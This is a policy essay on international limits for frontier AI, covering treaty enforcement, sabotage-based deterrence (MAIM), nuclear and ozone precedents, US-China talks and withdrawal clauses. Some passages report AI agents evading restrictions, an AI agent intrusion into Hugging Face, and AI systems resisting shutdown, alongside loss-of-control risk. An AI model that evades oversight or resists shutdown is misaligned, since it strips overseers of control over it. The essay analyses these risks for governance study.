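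Supporters of the strikes can say that the attacks wrecked in days what two decades of resolutions had failed to stop. Critics can answer that Iran accumulated its 60 per cent uranium only after the United States left an agreement that was working. Both are right, and nobody knows what Iran would have done otherwise. But bombs can destroy only equipment whose location the attacker knows, and they cannot show that nothing is left. This limitation would be more serious for AI, because a copy of a model could survive on a drive elsewhere after a missile wrecked the data centre where it was trained.

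### Enforcement in the Scher draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out a much faster process than the IAEA's. A government accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's council orders a challenge inspection, the accused government must admit the team within 24 hours. After finding a violation, the council can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

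Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls should work well against a country that has few chips and cannot make its own, but they would do little to stop one that already has enough for a prohibited training run. Economic sanctions would not interrupt a training run either, though they may change a government's mind over years.

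The draft therefore permits Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a government must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must say publicly what it is attacking and what conditions would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

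Any party may launch such an attack on "credible evidence" without a prior vote, and the council reviews it afterwards. The council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a finding that it had broken the limits or that its attack was unjustified. Enforcement between these two governments therefore ultimately depends on the threat of force.

Scher and colleagues argue that this threat would exist anyway, and that writing it down makes it clearer and easier to restrain. The first claim is stronger than the second. They cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran, aimed largely at nuclear sites, as a precedent, but a war that killed the country's leader followed eight months later. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate after missiles had hit its data centres.

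The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might take years to develop. The Charter also prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. Members could arguably consent in advance to attacks on their own soil, but that consent would not cover countries that had never joined.

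Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues more hopefully that cheating makes no sense, because a bomb gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its makers along with everyone else. This argument would certainly help with governments that believed it, but those that think they could keep control would still need deterring.

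### How quickly a state could break out

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping AI chips may make the breakout time too short. If states destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on monitoring and political will to stop a violator in time. The table shows how long installed and connected chips would take to complete runs of different sizes at 40 per cent of full speed.

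| H100s | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

Under the draft's deadlines, at least six days could pass between a complaint and the arrival of inspectors. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twenty times the draft's limit. No procedure that starts with a complaint could prevent such a breach.

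Crossing the limit is less serious than it looks, though, because a violator that started from nothing would have to go well beyond 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to gain much. Companies have already trained far larger models, which the draft would leave in use. Going that far would take months with 100,000 chips, which might give other governments time to act if they had decided on their response beforehand, but it could take only weeks with a million. The draft shortens the time by gathering chips into a few large sites. These are easier to inspect, but a government that expelled the inspectors would have a training cluster ready to use. Limits on the links between groups of chips would delay the violator, which would have to rewire the building first.

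A violator could also start from an existing model and improve it with much less computing power. If that model were already good enough to do AI research, nobody could say with confidence how long the remaining work would take.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some writers think threats could restrain the leading powers without a treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, by corrupting training runs, attacking the computers over a network or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. Because each side knows this, neither should make the attempt. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or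 MAIM.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state would attack a dangerous AI project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the saboteur need not be identifiable, since the risk of losing the project is enough to deter.

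For such a standoff to work, each side must be able to see what the other is building and to damage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both as conditions of stability, and the standoff itself as a possible default if states agree on nothing else. The two governments also need a shared idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", AI research done entirely by AI systems, as the trigger. They recommend that states talk regularly about such triggers, prepare escalating responses starting with minor sabotage, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

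### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the Scher draft, argues that other countries probably couldn't monitor the proposed line. AI companies automate their research gradually, so no single moment would clearly justify an attack. A foreign government would have to decide whether to attack based on stolen documents and satellite images, when even the developers often can't predict what their next model will do. Hendrycks and Schmidt's plan would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

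Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact lines. No country has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response. They also say that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that the transition would be too fast for a response. The comparison with the power grid is weak in one respect, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a company could automate its research in secret.

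MIRI also questions whether sabotage would stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, say that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival wreck it.

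A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose success would be worth G to a government, the project costs c, and sabotage stops it with probability q, causing further damage L. Racing is then worth (1 − q)G − qL − c. If halting is worth nothing, the threat deters when

q ≥ (G − c) / (G + L)

With G = 100, c = 10 and no further damage, sabotage must succeed 90 per cent of the time. If the attacker also threatens damage of 50 to other targets, such as power stations, 60 per cent is enough. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why MIRI worries that states would move from attacking AI projects to threatening much wider harm. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a determined rival, because they would make the rival spend money on protection, discourage the riskiest methods and reveal the rival's intentions.

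Critics also fear that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame it on the race itself. They argue that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to waiting for a rival's superintelligence, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a fair reply to people who think the alternative to MAIM is calm competition. It is less convincing as a reason to prefer MAIM to a treaty, because governments could check a compute limit more easily than how far a rival has automated its research.

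The balance could also change as defences improve. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that fully protecting them would slow a developer down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence combined with cooperation, warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten only missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Better algorithms would make this worse by letting developers use smaller, more easily hidden sites.

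MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, when outsiders can see more and a violator is further from building dangerous AI. That is close to a compute treaty backed by threats. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include inspection and enforcement, and they expect fear of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept both. In Iran, however, the attacks led to less inspection. China or the United States might likewise expel foreign inspectors after a first act of sabotage, leaving its rival to guess what was happening in the remaining data centres.

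## Unequal terms, inducements and the positions of governments

Sabotage and sanctions make a limit harder or more damaging to break. Governments have also offered technology, trade or money to states that accept one. They have needed such offers most when the limit was unequal, as it is in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, but they may keep their own. Every other member renounces such weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and requires members that have the technology to help spread it. Article VI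 commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament.

About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although France and China waited until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs before it joined in 1991.

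The offer of civilian technology explains only part of this. Japan and West Germany had American protection. Many other members had no prospect of building a bomb and mainly wanted their neighbours to renounce one as well. The treaty treats such neighbours equally, which probably matters more to them than the privileges of five distant nuclear powers.

India has always contested those privileges, and after its 1998 tests its government called the system "nuclear apartheid". States inside the treaty complain that the five haven't met their disarmament obligations. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five are modernising their forces. The five reply that Article VI requires negotiations and sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty includes concluding the negotiations, but it set no deadline either.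 In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The rewards for restraint have also been unreliable. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their usual conditions, so it could buy reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs and staying outside the treaty. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain signed in 1994, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. A government that gives up an AI programme would have to ask whether the promises made in return would hold for decades.

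Dodge and Hochberg think such inducements are dangerous in themselves. They point to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, and argue that some of the equipment and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. India's first test, in 1974, supports them, because the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied. But that sale came before the treaty, and India had only promised to use the reactor peacefully, with no inspections. The case is a better argument for checking what recipients do with the technology than for refusing to share it.

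### Trade and money in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol imposes stricter terms on rich countries than on poor ones. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-destroying chemicals per person a year could delay each cut by ten years. In 1990 the parties added a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. It began with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have the same number of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

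The protocol also penalises countries that stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later barred imports from non-members of refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. A non-member could keep trading if it proved it was keeping to the limits. Every UN member has now joined.

Trade limits and aid can partly replace each other. Suppose compliance would cost a country 4 units a year, and losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it 10. Without aid, it gains by joining once members account for 40 per cent of that trade. With 2 units of aid, 20 per cent is enough. The early members therefore have to pay the most in aid, since each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest.

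### What an AI bargain could offer

An AI treaty would probably be unequal too, because American and Chinese companies are so far ahead of everyone else. Under the Scher draft, they could keep using the models they had already trained, while a French or Indian developer could never train one as large. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date. But nuclear weapons earn their owners nothing, whereas American and Chinese companies could sell their models to the countries that had promised not to build competitors.

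The leading countries could offer others chips, model weights or use of their models over a network. Network access would be the easiest to give, because they can monitor it and switch it off. Recipients have good reason to want something harder to withdraw. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the company couldn't check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. A country that had given up its own models in exchange for access to these would have suddenly lost that access.

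Countries that import nuclear fuel had the same worry. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. An AI treaty could set up a comparable reserve of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed a similar arrangement, with shared regional pools of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100 GPUs for one such pool would cost about $310 million, excluding the building and electricity. Those GPUs could exceed the training limit in the Scher draft in three days, so inspectors would have to monitor the pool like any other large site.

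The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) also links restraint to sharing the benefits of AI, though in general terms. Others prefer penalties. dpa-AFX reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said in a video message to the Barbados summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to shut out AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

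The Montreal precedent offers these plans only limited encouragement. Its trade limits worked because the largest producers of CFCs, including the United States, were members from the start. Similar limits could help the United States and China bring other countries into a treaty they both supported. They would do much less to bring in the United States, because members that refused to trade with it would lose their best supply of chips and models. The protocol's parties also considered barring imports from non-members of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible, because customs officers had nothing to test for. Customs officers would have the same problem with most goods designed with AI.

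### Washington and Beijing

In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until Xi met President Trump in Beijing in May 2026. According to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, a Chinese spokesman then said the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, confirming earlier remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Shortly afterwards, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the US government had issued no similar statement.

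The two governments settled more of the details at their September summit in Washington. According to the White House fact sheet, they promised to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (summarised in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The fact sheet didn't make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

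Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that both governments would have to make their AI companies report serious incidents before the governments could agree on when to notify each other through such a channel. He expected that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The July intrusion into Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but might not have met Chan's.

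Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. China's state news agency gave a broader version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

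An oral promise can bind a state, as in 1933, when the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to its foreign minister's spoken assurance about Greenland. But that assurance was on record, whereas the Shenzhen understanding rests on a minister's summary in a television interview. His two phrases also differ in scope, since one covers any military decision and the other only major actions. He did not say what counts as involvement. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 36 seconds for each, and neither government could tell from outside whether the other's officers were really deciding. A recent American decision, moreover, suggests a move toward autonomy. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that on 30 September, seven weeks before the meeting, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced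 a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

Neither summit produced a commitment to slow or cap AI development. Bessent told CNBC the United States "must stay ahead" and that its companies' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese users rent abroad. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips. China would therefore have little reason to accept limits in return for H200s, and Washington was not offering anything better.

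In September Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and at the UN he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". But after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. These remarks leave hardly any room for a cap on training, but they are compatible with each other if he means rules that the US and China agree between themselves and that cost their companies little.

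Beijing talks more favourably about international governance but is no keener to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to pace their development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A state-backed newspaper accused Amodei of trying to hold China back. But China's internet regulator warns in its own safety framework that AI could develop beyond people's ability to control it, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its aim is an equal and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI, according to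 a foreign ministry spokeswoman quoted in Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). The proposal appeals to countries that fear exclusion, and it would have them develop AI together without limiting anyone.

### The United Nations and everyone else

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all member states to discuss it. The panel called the Hugging Face intrusion "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI.

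At the General Assembly's opening week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Their proposals differed widely. Britain wanted global principles, Türkiye a UN convention and Austria an agreement on autonomous weapons. Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders signed, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators, and suggested exploring an international institution that could set and verify standards.

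Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, then proposed the framework convention mentioned earlier. He named the lack of trust between countries as the main obstacle and suggested that they start with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had backed the idea by 23 November. The General Assembly was due to hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue was set for May 2027. Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) had asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, but by late November they had not opened negotiations on any.

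The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Its organisers did not seek a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and finish it within a year, with independent oversight. He was due to leave office five weeks later, so his successor would have to pursue the proposal.

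Much of the summit dealt with inequality. A UN official said that rich countries had about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and poor countries had six. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres had also proposed a global fund to train people and build expertise. This would differ from the Montreal fund, which paid countries to meet a limit, because the Bridgetown proposals contain no limit. If governments create the fund first, they will have given away one of their better inducements before they have a limit to ask for in return. But a country with no trained regulators can't comply with a treaty or judge whether to join one, so some of the money would have to come early.

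### The case for refusing limits

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to reject AI arms control. They argue that China would sign a treaty intending to break it. American courts and agencies would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't have to. Since China is behind in models and chips, slowing everyone else would help it catch up. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies knew about and left unpunished, and the Soviet Union's poor compliance record. They also cite the strategist Colin Gray, who thought that rivals hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to abide by it. The side that complies may also end up knowing less about the forbidden technology, because only the side that cheats goes on studying it.

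They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny rivals the inputs to AI, including chips, chipmaking machines, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West could keep control of these inputs for another five to ten years, and they want it to use that time to develop AI as fast as possible.

History gives them some support. The Soviet biological programme shows that a state can sign a ban and secretly build a huge industry in breach of it. Gray's argument is harder to fit to the INF Treaty, under which hostile powers destroyed their missiles and let each other watch. China's record is mixed. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about six years, and researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then acted against illegal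 producers, and the emissions fell. But this was a small sacrifice compared with giving up a lead in AI.

Democracies sometimes break or abandon their commitments, so the claim that they comply is too simple. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, and it left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran while Iran was keeping to the limits. But democracies usually do so in public, which gives the other side time to react. A secret breach is the greater danger in a treaty on AI, and Dodge and Hochberg are probably right on that narrower point.

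Their account of what China wants has looked weaker since they published it in July. Amodei's appeal in September gave Beijing a good opportunity to slow its American rivals by treaty, but Beijing attacked it. They could answer that China wants rules that bind only other countries, and that Amodei also favoured tighter restrictions on China. But the episode suggests that China is less eager for limits than they say.

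Their argument also contains a tension. They describe AI systems that resist being shut down as developing "a mind of their own", yet conclude that the United States should go as quickly as possible. They think the best defence against a sophisticated AI is a better one, which assumes that the better one will follow instructions.

### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban reject that assumption. MIRI (2026) argues that building a superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, no matter who won the race. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and proposed the low compute cap described earlier, wants a worldwide ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* (2026), he compares the AI industry's lobbying and regulation with those of the tobacco industry.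 *A Narrow Path*, a plan he co-wrote in 2024, proposes a ban that would last at least 20 years and also cover AI that improves other AI at machine speed.

A ban on superintelligence has an advantage over the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain because no country could keep what others renounced, although the United States and China would still lead in ordinary AI. The ban has few supporters in government so far. One is US Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

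Supporters of a ban and supporters of a race disagree about two probabilities in particular: how likely a rival is to cheat successfully, and how likely the builders of superintelligence are to lose control of it. Take an American official who values winning the race at 1, a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 0.9, a Chinese victory at 0.3 and loss of control at 0. The official thinks the United States would win a race 80 per cent of the time. Let *d* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and *c* the chance that China successfully cheats on a ban. The race is then worth

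(1 − d)(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.86(1 − d)

and the ban is worth

0.9(1 − c) + 0.3c(1 − d)

| Chance that China cheats successfully | The ban is better if the chance of losing control is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 37% |

These values are invented, and an official who ranked the outcomes differently would get different thresholds. With these values, someone who puts the chances of cheating and of losing control at 30 per cent each should prefer a ban. Dodge and Hochberg think cheating is nearly certain, so by the same values they would race even if the risk of losing control were high.

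Evidence could narrow some of this disagreement. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspections cannot measure how chips are used. Engineers could test this claim by having one team try to hide a forbidden training run in a working data centre while another tried to find it. If the second team usually failed, a treaty that depended on such checks would be a bad idea, whatever China's intentions. Researchers can also measure how far American models lead Chinese ones each year, and how many restricted chips still reach China. Those figures would show whether denying China chips is working and how long it delays Chinese developers.

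China's intentions are harder to test. A record of honest reports through the incident channel would be mildly encouraging, but a government can report accidents honestly and still cheat when far more is at stake. The risk of losing control of AI is harder still to test. Experiments and incidents can show that today's models sometimes evade restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and better methods of control might make this rarer. But this evidence cannot show in advance how a much more capable system would behave, so a government that waits for proof may get it only after someone builds the system it wanted to prevent. Even with the same evidence, two governments could reasonably accept different levels of risk, and one that would lose a large lead under a ban is likely to demand more proof than one that expects to lose the race.

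## Withdrawal, expiry and the lifting of limits

Governments that disagree about how much risk to accept may still sign the same limit if each can leave it later. Many treaties therefore contain a withdrawal clause, which sets out when a party may leave and how much notice it must give. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes such clauses as insurance in case other members leave or circumstances change.

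Suppose a government expects to gain 4 units a year from a ten-year limit, but sees a 20 per cent chance that conditions will change immediately and it will lose 20 units a year instead. If it can't leave, the limit's expected value is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 = −8, and it refuses to sign. If it can leave on a year's notice, its worst loss falls from 200 to 20 and the expected value rises to 28.

The same clause makes the limit less valuable to everyone else. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that governments have less reason to invest in keeping an agreement if they fear their partners will quit. This matters most for limits meant to last a long time. If the United States and China each had a 3 per cent chance of leaving an AI treaty in any year, the chance that both would still be members after 20 years would be about 30 per cent. If each had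 a 1 per cent chance of leaving, it would be about 67 per cent.

### The rules on leaving

Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The wording goes back to the 1963 test ban. Most require the state to explain what the events were, but Helfer (2012) points out in *Terminating Treaties* that the state can generally judge for itself whether they justify leaving. When the United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia called this a mistake but had no legal way to stop it.

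| Treaty | Notice a leaving state must give | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | Two years, no reasons needed | Japan, 1934 |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | Three months, with reasons | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Three months, with reasons | Nobody |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972** | Six months, with reasons | United States, 2001 |
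| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Six months, with reasons | United States, 2019 |
| **New START, 2010** | Three months, with reasons | Nobody, but it expired in 2026 |
| **Nuclear ban treaty, 2017** | Twelve months, with reasons, and no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody |

If a treaty has no terms on withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules. The parties can end the treaty at any time if they all agree. A single state can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. The lawyers who prepared the convention disagreed about which treaties allowed a state to withdraw on its own. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, wanted disarmament treaties to continue indefinitely, but the final text doesn't list which kinds of treaty allow withdrawal and which don't.

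A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. The change must be unforeseen, must remove an essential basis of the state's consent, and must radically transform the duties it still has to perform. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a likely case would be a country outside an AI treaty gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. That argument would probably fail, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty would foresee that outsiders might catch up.

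During the notice period a state keeps all its treaty duties, and it remains responsible for earlier breaches after it has left. These rules apply only to treaties. The United States could leave the 2015 agreement with Iran immediately because it regarded that agreement as a political commitment rather than a treaty.

Omitting an exit clause from a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN rejected the attempt, and in 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant. It remained a party, but its citizens gained few of the rights in the covenant.

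In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) found exit clauses in 86 of 142 randomly sampled treaties, or about 60 per cent. More than half of the security agreements had none. Where treaties required notice, the period was usually twelve or six months. Notice periods tended to be longer when members would be tempted to cheat, which suggests that negotiators use them to discourage sudden exits. Most of the sampled treaties had only two parties, so the findings are weaker evidence about treaties with many members. Withdrawal is uncommon, though not extremely rare. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties he examined between 1945 and 2004.

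### Three endings

The Washington Naval Treaty was to last at least until the end of 1936, and any party could end it then by giving two years' notice. Japan, whose navy resented its smaller share of the tonnage, gave notice on 29 December 1934. Its notice ended the treaty for all five parties. The powers met in London a year later to negotiate a replacement, but Japan walked out when the others refused it equality.

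The Japanese navy requested designs for the battleship *Yamato* in October 1934, before Japan gave notice of withdrawal. Construction began in November 1937, and the finished ship was nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. The notice period therefore delayed construction but not design work. It also gave Britain and the United States two years to design new battleships.

North Korea gave its neighbours much less time. In March 1993, after the IAEA had demanded a special inspection, North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension and said its withdrawal would take effect the next day, blaming American hostility and a resolution of the IAEA's Board.

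Many governments did not accept this. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but it has no rule for pausing one with a day left. If North Korea had revoked its first notice, it had to give another three months' notice. Some lawyers also doubted that a state already in breach of its safeguards could escape the consequences by leaving the treaty. Its members never formally settled the matter, and Finke notes that the United States still considers North Korea to be in violation.

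The dispute had little practical effect. A state that withdraws must notify the UN Security Council, which gives the Council time to respond, but the Council imposed no sanctions over the withdrawal. In 2003 North Korea began extracting plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that inspectors had kept under seal. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea had kept the material for a bomb while it was a member, so it needed little more than the inspectors' departure to start using it.

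In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty, citing a Russian cruise missile it had complained about since 2014. It left on 2 August and 16 days later tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. The treaty had allowed research on such missiles, and American engineers had begun it in 2017. Russia promised not to deploy missiles of this kind before the United States did, but dropped the promise in August 2025.

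A limit with a fixed term lapses unless relations between the parties are good enough to renew or replace it when the term ends. New START expired this way on 5 February 2026, without either party withdrawing. It was to last ten years, with an extension of no more than five, which the United States and Russia agreed just before it would have lapsed in February 2021. Two years later Russia suspended its participation, though the treaty had no clause for this, and said it would still respect the caps. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for one more year if the United States did too, but the two sides signed nothing before the treaty expired.

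Wan and colleagues see these endings as part of a longer decline. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. They made the count at a two-day research event in April 2026, where about 60 people worked with Uppsala University's arms control data. They sorted the treaties into four levels of oversight but don't report checking whether other researchers would sort them the same way. They also counted new agreements, not those still in force. IAEA and OPCW inspectors still work under older treaties, and dozens of states accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol in the 2000s. The count is therefore better evidence that rivals have stopped agreeing to new inspections than that inspection has collapsed.

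### Conditions for lifting a limit on AI

Most arms control negotiators assumed that the weapons they limited would always be dangerous, so they planned only for states that wanted to leave a treaty early. Many supporters of limits on AI, by contrast, hope to lift them once developers can build more capable systems safely. Finke surveyed naval, nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found that none had a test for deciding whether it had achieved its purpose.

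Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute, that some weaker countries have stayed out, and that no member can switch off another's chips. The parties would raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions. Finke grades seven options for these conditions on four criteria, given here from most to least important. A condition should be *accurate*, meaning that it is met only when the danger has been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to block it. It should preserve *sovereignty*, mainly by leaving a government some way out if it changes its mind. It should be *verifiable*, so that everyone can see whether the parties have met it, and it should have a successful *precedent*.

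| Condition for lifting the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all must agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
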